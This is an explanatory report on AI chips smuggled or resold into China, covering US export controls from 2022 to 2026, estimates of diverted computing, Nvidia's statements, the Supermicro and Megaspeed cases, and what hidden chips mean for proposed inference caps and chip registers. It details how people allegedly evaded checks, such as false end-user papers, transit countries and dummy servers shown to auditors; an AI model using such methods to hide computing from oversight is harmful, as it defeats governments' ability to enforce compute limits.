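# Smuggled and gray-market AI chips as computing capacity outside any register

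## Which chips count as smuggled, gray-market or unregistered

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic that AI models use, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones: the A100, then the H100 and H200, then the B200 and B300. Since October 2022 the United States has forbidden companies to export the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. Several hundred thousand have probably reached China anyway, through shell companies, brokers and cloud firms. The number matters to export-control officials. It also matters to people who want governments to limit the computing used for automated AI research, because such a limit can be enforced only on chips that governments can find.

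An H200 sells online in the United States for roughly $30,000 to $34,000, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Buyers usually get eight of these chips in a server, a single case with fast links that let the chips share a model too big for any one of them. Each server fits in a van, and a large data center holds thousands of them.

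Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training sets a model's internal numbers by passing enormous amounts of data through it. Inference runs the trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer or a day's work by a software agent. An H100 can do either, and IFP expects inference to take up to two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026.

Since the chips differ so much in speed, a bare count of them says little. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of smuggling so far, defines it by a chip's rate of dense 8-bit operations per second ("dense" means that the rating takes no credit for skipping zeros). For a mixed stock of chips, with $n_i$ chips of type $i$ and a peak rate $r_i$ for each type,

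$$\text{H100e} = \sum_i n_i \, \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{H100}}}.$$

An H100 performs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ such operations per second. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, a ratio that can be derived from Epoch's figures for one scheme. The scheme allegedly moved about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, and Epoch counts them as 141,000 H100e. If the other 40,000 chips count as one each, the B200s account for the remaining 101,000. IFP's figures imply a slightly lower ratio, about 2.3. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100e. The unit measures only peak arithmetic performance, so an H200 scores the same as an H100 even though it has more and faster memory, which helps considerably in inference.

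### The export controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, announced the first controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They took effect two weeks later. The bureau's main stated reasons were that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction and to speed up military decisions. It also cited human rights abuses.

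The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia promptly made the A800, a version for the Chinese market that fell below the limits, according to the South China Morning Post's *US further restricts China from AI chips to hinder military development*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that Nvidia designed its China chips around the data-exchange limit. These chips kept most of their value for training large models.

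BIS closed that gap a year later. With *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it replaced the data-exchange test with one based on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800. Under the new thresholds, as CSET describes them, a data-center chip needs a regular licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it has at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre of silicon. The density test stops a seller from getting round the limit with many smaller but equally modern chips. BIS also began requiring a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. This ended sales of the A800 and its successor, the H800.

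Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. The chip was weak when measured in H100e but sold well. Epoch estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth, or around 220,000 H100e. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence (Nvidia 2025), and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. According to MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025), the government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The US reversed the decision in July, but China then restricted H20 imports itself, so the trade did not resume.

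On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X pass, but the B200 is far too fast. The rule also limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. It requires an independent American laboratory to test at least a sample of each shipment, the buyer to screen its own customers, and the applicant to list remote users based in or owned from China or several other countries. IFP estimates that the volume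 limit would allow up to about a million H200s.

### Smuggling, resale, lawful purchase and renting

Whether a given chip counts as smuggled depends on its route as well as its model. Under the January rule an H200 may go from the United States to a Chinese buyer if BIS grants a licence. If a firm in a third country sends the identical chip on to the same buyer, BIS still presumes that it would refuse. A smuggled chip, then, is one that someone has moved into China without the licence that US rules demand. The step at which it leaves its declared buyer or destination is called diversion, and it often involves a pass-through company, a firm that buys chips in its own name for a hidden customer. (IFP uses "diversion" for something else, the loss of chip supply to American customers when factories fill Chinese orders.)

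The gray market consists of brokers and vendors who resell controlled chips inside China. Epoch notes that this resale breaks no Chinese law, although BIS claims authority over transfers inside China and would refuse most of them. Gray-market chips are mostly smuggled chips being resold. Epoch makes one estimate from cases of diversion and another from the resale market. It treats both as estimates of the same quantity, so adding them would count the same chips twice. The combined median is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025.

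China also has many AI chips that were not smuggled. Its companies bought A100s before the controls began, A800s and H800s until late 2023, and H20s after that. Licensed H200s and Chinese-made chips also belong in this group. In an account of who owns the world's AI chips, Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, which can overstate a chip's real performance.

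Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad are a separate category. A developer in Hangzhou can run its models over a network on servers in Malaysia without any chip crossing a border. CSET pointed out in 2023 that the new rules allowed this as long as the company renting out the chips was not itself Chinese, and Epoch leaves rented capacity out of its smuggling estimate because US rules generally permitted it. Under the November 2026 rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), however, controlled chips now need a licence if they are going to data centers that supply significant computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. Estimates of "Chinese AI compute" can differ a lot depending on whether they include rented chips, and many news stories do not make this clear.

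### Inference caps and the register they need

An inference cap is a proposed limit on how much computing may go into running AI models. The simplest version, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, would cap both training and the rate at which any one AI system may run, with the second cap initially set at $10^{20}$ operations per second. That is about 50,000 H100s running at their peak 8-bit rate. Other proposals would restrict only the developer's own research, not ordinary customers' use. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative ideas from the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, a company might have to use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave 5% for making its models more capable, including the AI systems that do this research. IFP similarly aims to move computing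 from risky automated research to customers or safety work if such research crosses a danger threshold.

Proponents care about inference because of a simple piece of arithmetic. Suppose a developer has an AI system that can replace a human researcher. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the number of copies it can run as

$$N = \frac{A \, K_{\text{inf}}}{c},$$

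where $K_{\text{inf}}$ is the computing available for inference, $A$ the quality of the developer's algorithms and $c$ the computing that one copy needs. Twice the inference computing buys twice the researchers, and if their work raises $A$, the same chips support still more of them. A cap on $K_{\text{inf}}$ slows this loop, though it does not stop $A$ from rising.

How much it slows research is less certain, because researchers also need computing for experiments. The same paper describes this trade-off with an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above one, extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below one, they cannot, and a developer that already runs many copies would lose little from a moderate limit on their number. The case for capping inference in particular, rather than all research computing, therefore depends partly on the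 value of $\sigma$, which economists have not settled.

Enforcing any such cap requires knowing where the chips are. Even the AI Futures Project's percentages can be checked only if auditors know a company's total computing capacity, because a company with an undeclared data center could report 5% whatever its true share. International versions are more demanding. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call monitoring inference difficult because all inference must be known. They would track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret data centers, since software increasingly lets many small sites work as one and the supply chain for chips is narrow.

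The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the AI Futures Project's plan for a US–China deal, describes how a register would work. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centers that house the chips would all register with the government and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. The threshold for inclusion can be very low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any group of chips above 16 H100 equivalents (H100e) outside monitored facilities. Two ordinary H100 servers are just within that limit, but a single server with eight B200s, at about 20 H100e, exceeds it.

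### Hidden from whom

A smuggled chip is hidden from the country that tried to stop its export. An unregistered chip, as used here, is a working AI chip whose location and owner are unknown to whoever enforces a limit on computing. The two categories overlap and are often confused, but a chip can belong to either one without the other. No inference cap is in force today, so no register exists yet, but we can ask which chips an enforcer would be able to list on the day a cap began.

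Many smuggled chips might appear on a register if China's government helped compile it. Gray-market sellers don't hide from the Chinese authorities and have little reason to. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces in 2024, according to Epoch AI. A warehouse full of servers also needs a power contract and a landlord, so Beijing could probably find most large clusters of smuggled chips fairly quickly. It is less clear whether Beijing would declare them to Washington, since a full declaration would also expose the brokers and front companies that supplied them.

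Which chips count as unregistered therefore depends on who enforces the limit. Under a cap that the United States imposes on its own companies, every chip in China is outside the scheme, whether a Chinese firm smuggled its B200s, bought its H20s lawfully or ordered from Huawei. Under a joint US–China agreement, the answer depends on which chips each government knows about and is willing to disclose to the other. The licensed H200s would be among the easiest chips in China to trace, because their sellers had to file papers about the buyers and the remote users.

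Lawfully sold chips may also go untracked. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that an agreement must control any capacity large enough to break it, and find that seven of the eight proposals they compare include a register of chip locations. They then use Epoch's ownership data to see how many chips such a register would have to find. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming a company. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

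That finding covers only public information. A government that could demand Nvidia's sales records would trace more of the chips, at least to their first buyer. Still, if a fifth of the 3.36 million proved untraceable, that fifth would roughly equal Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled into China through 2025.

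## Three views of how much diverted chips matter

Hardly anyone now denies that controlled chips reach China. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). People disagree about how much this matters. Nvidia has long treated smuggling as a minor problem that does the buyers little good. Researchers at two Washington organisations, and some members of Congress, think it is large enough to undermine the export controls. Epoch AI's analysts believe China has obtained a lot of computing this way but remains far behind the United States.

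### Nvidia's case that diversion is marginal

In May 2025 Nvidia dismissed smuggling claims by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, as "tall tales". Anthropic wanted tighter controls, and Nvidia accused it of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI, Fortune reported. Later that month Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told Bloomberg News in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." In Fortune's account of the interview, his main reason was the size and weight of the hardware. Nvidia's newest product at the time, Grace Blackwell, could put 72 AI chips into one system weighing nearly two tons. Huang called such systems "fairly easy to keep track of" and said customers know the rules and monitor themselves (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says 'There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion'*). His point about weight is a good one for these large systems, but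 Nvidia's partners also sell chips of the same generation in eight-chip servers, which are much easier to move.

Two months later, the Financial Times reported in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* that the B200 was widely available on a "rampant" Chinese black market. Nvidia replied with a different argument, calling data centers cobbled together from smuggled products "a losing proposition, both technically and economically", as quoted in Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a 'losing proposition'* (2025). The company said data centers need service and support, which it does not provide for unauthorised products.

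Huang's Taipei claim was about how many chips leak, while this one is about how useful they are afterwards, so it could be true even if many chips leak. The technical half of the claim is plausible because operators of a large cluster have to keep thousands of chips, cables and switches working together, which takes a steady supply of spare parts and software fixes. Lawful owners can get these from Nvidia, but the owner of a smuggled cluster has to find another repairer or keep extra machines to strip for parts. The economic half concerns price. Epoch AI notes that resale prices in China can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged, so even if nothing breaks, a buyer who pays double gets half as much computing for the money.

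Nvidia kept up both arguments for a while. According to Gizmodo, it dismissed as "far-fetched" reports that smugglers built fake data centers to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China in pieces. Huang repeated in a November 2025 interview that there was no evidence of diversion. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the interview took place on 20 November, the same day a Justice Department press release announced arrests over Nvidia chips sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

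In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers to China. The company responded that diversion was "a losing proposition across the board" and that enforcement was "rigorous and effective" (Gerut, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*, 2026). When prosecutors brought a second case that month, Nvidia said the complaint showed that its due diligence "works well" (CRN, *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). In June Nvidia's head for Latin America denied that the region was a route into China and said that the company screens out suspicious bulk orders (Patrick, *Nvidia denies Latin America role in chip smuggling*). The same month Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told shareholders that building data centers with smuggled products was "a dead end" (recording broadcast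 by FTV News, 2026). His reason was the lack of support and repairs (Stan, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*, 2026).

By December the company had changed its position. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling", because the problem is too complex. *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China* (Cirrone, 2026) reported that he blamed a global supply chain with many tiers. Nvidia now has a chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls, and a technology called Fleet Intelligence that is meant to help detect smuggling. Huang still maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He left the "dead end" argument out of the written statement but did not withdraw it.

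Senators asked Huang mostly about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia's inspectors had got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". When Warren accused him of misleading the public, he answered, in Mollman's account, "It was not a lie", and said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. That may well be true, but it defends only what he said about Megaspeed. "No evidence of any AI chip diversion" was a claim about the whole market, and by November 2025 there was plenty of evidence against it. Nvidia also profits from selling chips abroad, so its assurances about how many are diverted deserve little weight by themselves.

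The argument from scale doesn't depend on Nvidia's claims. Gerut puts the current AI build-out at $700 billion. The largest alleged smuggling scheme involved servers worth $2.5 billion over two years, less than 0.4% of that. Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025 comes to about 3% of the world's stock of AI computing power. Even a think tank that is very worried about smuggling attributed only 6% of the inference capacity China acquired in 2024 to smuggled chips in its median case. On these figures, a government trying to locate the world's AI computing power could ignore smuggled chips and still account for nearly all of it.

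### The case that smuggling undermines the controls

At that think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote the fullest version of the opposing case. Their *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to "significantly" undermine American attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI.

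They first give reasons to expect smuggling, before looking for evidence of it. China has a long history of acquiring restricted American technology, and smugglers have rarely faced penalties. The incentive is also strong, because Nvidia's chips are faster, more plentiful and have better software support than anything Chinese developers can buy legally. Of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware is known, only two used Chinese chips.

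They also cite direct evidence. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, and Chinese resellers and start-ups told reporters that controlled chips were easy to get. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, although the two researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable. The four lines of argument are partly independent, so someone who distrusts online sellers would still have to explain why a profitable trade with few penalties had stayed small.

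Grunewald and Fist estimate that about 140,000 diverted chips reached China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their median estimates put these chips at 6% of China's new inference capacity, as already mentioned, and 10% of its new training capacity, but the ranges reached 30% and 40%. They expected the shares to rise because the United States acted in 2025 against two other major sources of China's computing. It restricted the H20 and investigated the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC over chips made for Huawei. Epoch AI's later figures fit that expectation. Its median for smuggled chips equals roughly a third of all the AI computing in China at the end of 2025, and the top of its range is more than half.

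They say enforcement is weak because BIS is small, with a total budget of $191 million. They calculate that smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than twice what the bureau spends on export enforcement in a year. Grunewald was blunter in *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*, calling for the United States to strengthen its export regime rather than weaken it, starting with smuggling.

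C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, emphasises how well the buyers adapt. It used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers, and concluded that China had shown a "sustained and adaptive ability" to get restricted chips by exploiting gaps between countries' enforcement. It could individually document only 56 chips bought by universities and research institutions, and 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS says that these findings "almost certainly understate" the volume, since it counted only chips named explicitly in the documents and covered just six months of government records. That is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us how much larger the true figure is, so the investigation is better evidence that China can get restricted chips than of how many it gets.

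The concern in Congress is bipartisan. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said at Huang's hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had made a more legal argument in a June letter to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its audit committee. Under BIS guidance, an exporter that ignores warning signs about a customer risks being treated as if it knew where the goods were going. Warren contrasted Huang's denials with recent prosecutions and wrote that stronger controls "are undermined when corporations ignore the diversion of prohibited exports". Her objection would apply to almost any quantity of diverted chips, because it concerns whether the rules bind the companies that are supposed to apply them.

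The highest figure in Warren's letter comes from Culper Research, a short-seller that makes money if Nvidia's share price falls. Culper alleged that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year. The allegation covers Southeast Asian intermediaries as well as illegal diversion, so even if it were right, the figure would not measure smuggling alone.

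### A serious leak in controls that still bind

One can accept most of this evidence and still think the controls largely work. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated who owned the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had over 70% of it. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any single top American company, and their share had been falling. These figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch acknowledged that smuggling might be significant but judged it unlikely to add up to the "millions of chips" China would need to close much of the gap.

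Epoch's detailed smuggling estimate, published three weeks later, is consistent with the remark. Without smuggled chips, the five American companies have about 14 times as much computing as all Chinese companies combined. Adding Epoch's median of 660,000 H100e to the Chinese total lowers the ratio to about nine to one. The top of Epoch's 90% interval, the range it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value, is 1.6 million H100e, which would make the ratio between five and six to one. Smuggling on that scale would matter a great deal to Chinese developers but still leave them far behind.

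Gray-market prices and demand also suggest that buyers turn to smuggled chips because the controls have made the alternatives scarce. Chinese companies would not pay gray-market vendors up to twice the manufacturer's price if they could easily get all the chips they wanted. Epoch AI observes that gray-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025. The Financial Times reported in a September 2024 headline, cited by CNAS, that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is at least one piece of evidence that fits this explanation poorly. But rental prices also reflect the many chips that Chinese firms bought lawfully and how many customers the data centers have.

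This view implies that the controls should be repaired. Epoch's numbers and Grunewald and Fist's recommendations are consistent on that point, since the 64% increase in BIS's budget that the CNAS report recommends would make little sense if the rules had already failed completely. Anthropic's position seems similar. According to Patrick, it alleged in 2026 that Chinese developers owed recent advances partly to smuggled processors. A year earlier it had called for tighter rules, arguing that American dominance depends on a "continued compute advantage", which assumes that the advantage still exists.

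Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more pessimistic about the controls. It argues that they will largely fail to slow Chinese AI on their own, and that smuggling is only part of the reason. A reader who agrees could accept all of Epoch's chip estimates and still expect the controls to achieve little, because a large gap in hardware may not produce an equally large gap between what US and Chinese models can do.

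### Implications for an inference cap

All of these people were arguing about export controls. None of the works cited above applies its view to an inference cap, so the implications below are inferences from their positions.

If Nvidia is right that smuggled data centers barely work without its help, the designers of a cap have little to fear from them and could concentrate on the large American companies that own most of the world's chips. Nvidia could also help enforce the cap by refusing service and software for any chip missing from the register. But if operators of smuggled clusters already manage without Nvidia, losing its support would not stop them from running models outside the cap.

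Smuggled chips are a tiny fraction of the world's computing, but they are large compared with what a cap might allow one company. Google owns about 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, so the AI Futures Project's 5% allowance for work on more capable models would give it 250,000. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is more than two and a half times that. Google's real allowance would be smaller, because it rents out part of its capacity. The smuggled chips have many owners, but a developer that held a tenth of them would have 66,000 H100e, about a quarter of Google's allowance and enough for a serious amount of unregulated research.

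The same arithmetic makes Epoch's position less reassuring. Smuggling does not close the gap with the United States because American companies have so many more chips. Under a cap, those companies would have to stop using most of their chips for research on more capable models, so the gap in chips available for that research would shrink. A level of smuggling that is tolerable under export controls might therefore be too high under a cap, especially one that binds only American companies. The cap's designers would need to estimate the hidden stock before choosing a limit, and revise the limit as the estimate changed.

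If smuggling does undermine the export controls, a worldwide cap would be even harder to enforce. It would probably depend on some of the same tools, such as declared buyers, site inspections and resale permits, which front companies have years of practice at evading. Demand for smuggled chips might also grow. People now smuggle them mainly because China cannot buy enough, but under a cap, developers in any country might want chips that no inspector knew about.

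### The cruxes

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. How much smuggling goes unseen? The detection rate is the share of diverted chips that ever appears in an indictment or a press investigation. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. At 80%, prosecutors and reporters have already found most of the chips, as one would expect if enforcement is as "rigorous and effective" as Nvidia said. At 10% the known cases, nearly 300,000 H100e, are a small part of the total, and C4ADS's warning about undercounting is the most important fact in the debate.

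2. How much inference do the chips deliver? CNAS and Epoch estimate how many chips arrived, and neither measures how much work they do. If Huang's "dead end" is even half true, many of them sit idle or broken, and a total in H100e exaggerates what China gained. If Chinese operators run them about as well as anyone else does, his argument has little left.

3. What should the chips be compared with? Epoch's median is about 3% of the world's computing, a third of China's, and roughly what the American developer xAI had at the end of 2025. A person who thinks smuggling trivial and a person who thinks it alarming can both quote the same estimate correctly. For an inference cap, the most relevant comparison is probably with the part of a leading developer's fleet that runs models, or with whatever share of it the cap would leave for research.

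4. How fast can the flow rise? Epoch found more smuggling in 2025 than in 2024, but partly because the United States had restricted the H20. It declines to predict what comes next, since looser export rules and the break-up of several large schemes could both reduce the trade. For a cap the growth rate may matter more than today's stock: a limit that was safe when governments agreed on it could stop being safe within a year or two.

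5. Could anyone find the chips? In May 2025 Huang thought Nvidia's systems easy to track, and in December 2026 he told senators that smuggling was too complex for any company to stop alone. Preventing diversion and locating the chips afterwards are different tasks, and the second might prove easier, at least for large clusters. If inspectors could find most of those, a cap might survive even the high estimates of smuggling. A much smaller stock would be a problem if its owners could spread it over hundreds of ordinary server rooms and still use it for research.

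## How controlled chips reach China: routes and documented cases

Most public knowledge of diversion comes from a handful of court cases and newspaper investigations, some much better established than others. A few defendants have pleaded guilty, while others deny the charges and are waiting for trial. In the case of the Singapore company Megaspeed, which may be the second largest, the US government has confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges.

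### From the factory to a Chinese buyer

The Supermicro indictment of March 2026 gives the fullest description of a route. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the indictment, with the caveat that everything in it is an allegation. Most other cases involve similar steps.

Nvidia sells chips to server makers, which build them into servers and sell the servers on. Nvidia knows how many chips each server maker bought, but it depends partly on its partners to learn who ended up with them. For example, when Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, the count was 50,000 too low, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

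The server maker receives a purchase order and documents naming the buyer as the end user. In the Supermicro case, the buyer was a Southeast Asian firm that prosecutors call Company-1. They allege that Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who ran Supermicro's Taiwan office, were working with brokers for customers in China and told Company-1's executives what to order. The two managers and Company-1 allegedly gave false documents to the Supermicro compliance staff responsible for checking the buyer.

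The US government sees very little at this stage. BIS examines a sale in advance only if someone applies for a licence, and for years exports to the main transit countries did not need one. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Los Angeles case involving shipments labelled for Malaysia and Singapore. The papers looked valid when the goods left the United States because neither destination then required a licence. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

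Supermicro assembled many of Company-1's servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Customs officers in a transit country can see servers arrive, and reporters have used the resulting import records. The officers have much less information when the same machines leave in unmarked or falsely marked boxes.

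Once the servers are in China, there is less need for secrecy because reselling them breaks no Chinese law. *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by The Star, reports that the Chinese parent of one of Nvidia's official partners told the authorities in Beijing that it had procured Supermicro servers containing banned Nvidia chips. So the pass-through company and the brokers know the whole route, while Nvidia, the auditors and the customs services each have only part of the information, some of it false.

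False paperwork doesn't always work. The US Department of Justice says that in October 2023 Tommy Shad English, of Atlanta, ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them containing controlled chips, supposedly for a buyer in Thailand. He allegedly certified that the servers were not going to China and made a part payment of more than $20 million in January 2024. The seller's staff then noticed that one of his associates had a company based in China, and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the emails. The order failed, and so did a later one for 500 servers, according to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. Prosecutors charged English and two associates in March 2026.

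In this case, the seller's ordinary checks worked. If the allegations are true, Company-1 had a great advantage over English because senior people inside the server maker were helping it.

### Supermicro and Company-1

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They put no definite value on any other diverted servers, though news stories often describe all $2.5 billion worth as smuggled. Prosecutors do say that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that "most" went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth was diverted. Its figure of about 80,000 chips for the whole scheme is its own conversion from dollars.

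The $510 million, about a fifth of two years' purchases, was allegedly diverted in about three weeks. There was good reason to hurry, because the United States had just cut off lawful H20 sales and was about to require permits for AI chip sales to Thailand, where Bloomberg's sources place Company-1. The United States later dropped the permit rule.

According to The Star, Company-1 brought in nearly $100 million in revenue in the quarter ending June 2024 and was at one point Supermicro's 11th most profitable customer. The rapid growth led Supermicro to audit the company and pause shipments in October 2024. Supermicro resumed them, paused them again in April 2025 and soon lifted that pause too, around the time the largest known shipments were leaving for China.

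In a third review, in August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reported. Prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at non-working dummies and the real machines had already gone to China. Company-1 allegedly paid for one auditor's entertainment away from the site. If Epoch's figure of 80,000 chips is about right and each server held eight, Company-1 had bought around 10,000 servers, so even if all 2,107 had been real, they would have made up only about a fifth of the total.

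Several days after the audit, BIS asked Supermicro to hold all shipments to Company-1. In December 2025 the Commerce Department inspected a warehouse itself. The defendants' side had allegedly prepared dummy servers again, but this time surveillance cameras recorded the preparations. An inspection the owner knows about in advance is evidently weak evidence that chips are where they should be, at least if nobody switches the machines on.

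Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, one of the three defendants and a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty in a Manhattan court on 8 October 2026, according to Freifeld (2026) in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The four counts include conspiracies to break US export controls, smuggle goods out of the country and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's article of the same title (2026). Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and a judge is due to sentence him in September 2027.

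His plea makes it much harder to doubt that the scheme was real, but it doesn't establish Liaw's guilt or how many servers arrived. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang is still at large in Taiwan, EconoTimes reported. Prosecutors have charged neither Supermicro nor Nvidia. Supermicro's chief executive has said that nobody at the company was involved except the people named in the indictment.

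The recipients of the servers are less certain. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Company-1 is OBON, a Bangkok company, and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several end customers. US authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba says it has no business relationship with OBON or Supermicro and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. Import records give some support to the claim about OBON but none to the claim about Alibaba. OBON's server imports fell steeply when Supermicro paused sales to Company-1 in October 2024 and climbed again the following April and May.

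### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company, so unlike a shell company it has a plausible reason to own many chips. It grew out of the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, in 2023. From then until November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia AI chips, known as GPUs (graphics processing units), worth at least $4.6 billion, according to Bloomberg's reporting as quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia's inspectors toured Megaspeed's sites, they catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

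That leaves some 50,000 GPUs that Megaspeed imported but inspectors did not find. Epoch assumes that 80% of them were B200s, which makes the total about 111,000 H100e. Nvidia also miscounted Megaspeed's purchases through partners by about 50,000 GPUs, but that is a separate discrepancy.

Missing chips may be in storage rather than smuggled, since a fast-growing cloud company may have thousands of servers in warehouses waiting for a building or a power connection. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it didn't say how many chips it found. Epoch's model therefore allows that none of the 50,000 went to China.

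Malaysian trade records both support and undermine this more innocent explanation. They show, as Stanciuc reported, that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025 alone. If Bloomberg's total of 136,000 includes these chips, and they arrived after inspectors finished counting, they would account for about a third of the gap. But Nvidia says that its June 2025 ban on sales to Megaspeed still applies, with an exception for parts and replacement components that the Commerce Department allowed. Someone apparently kept supplying Megaspeed with complete systems, or at least very large numbers of new chips, for months after Nvidia cut it off.

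Nvidia gave officials in Washington a list of eight data center operators it had visited, but two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed's largest landlord has also dropped it as a tenant.

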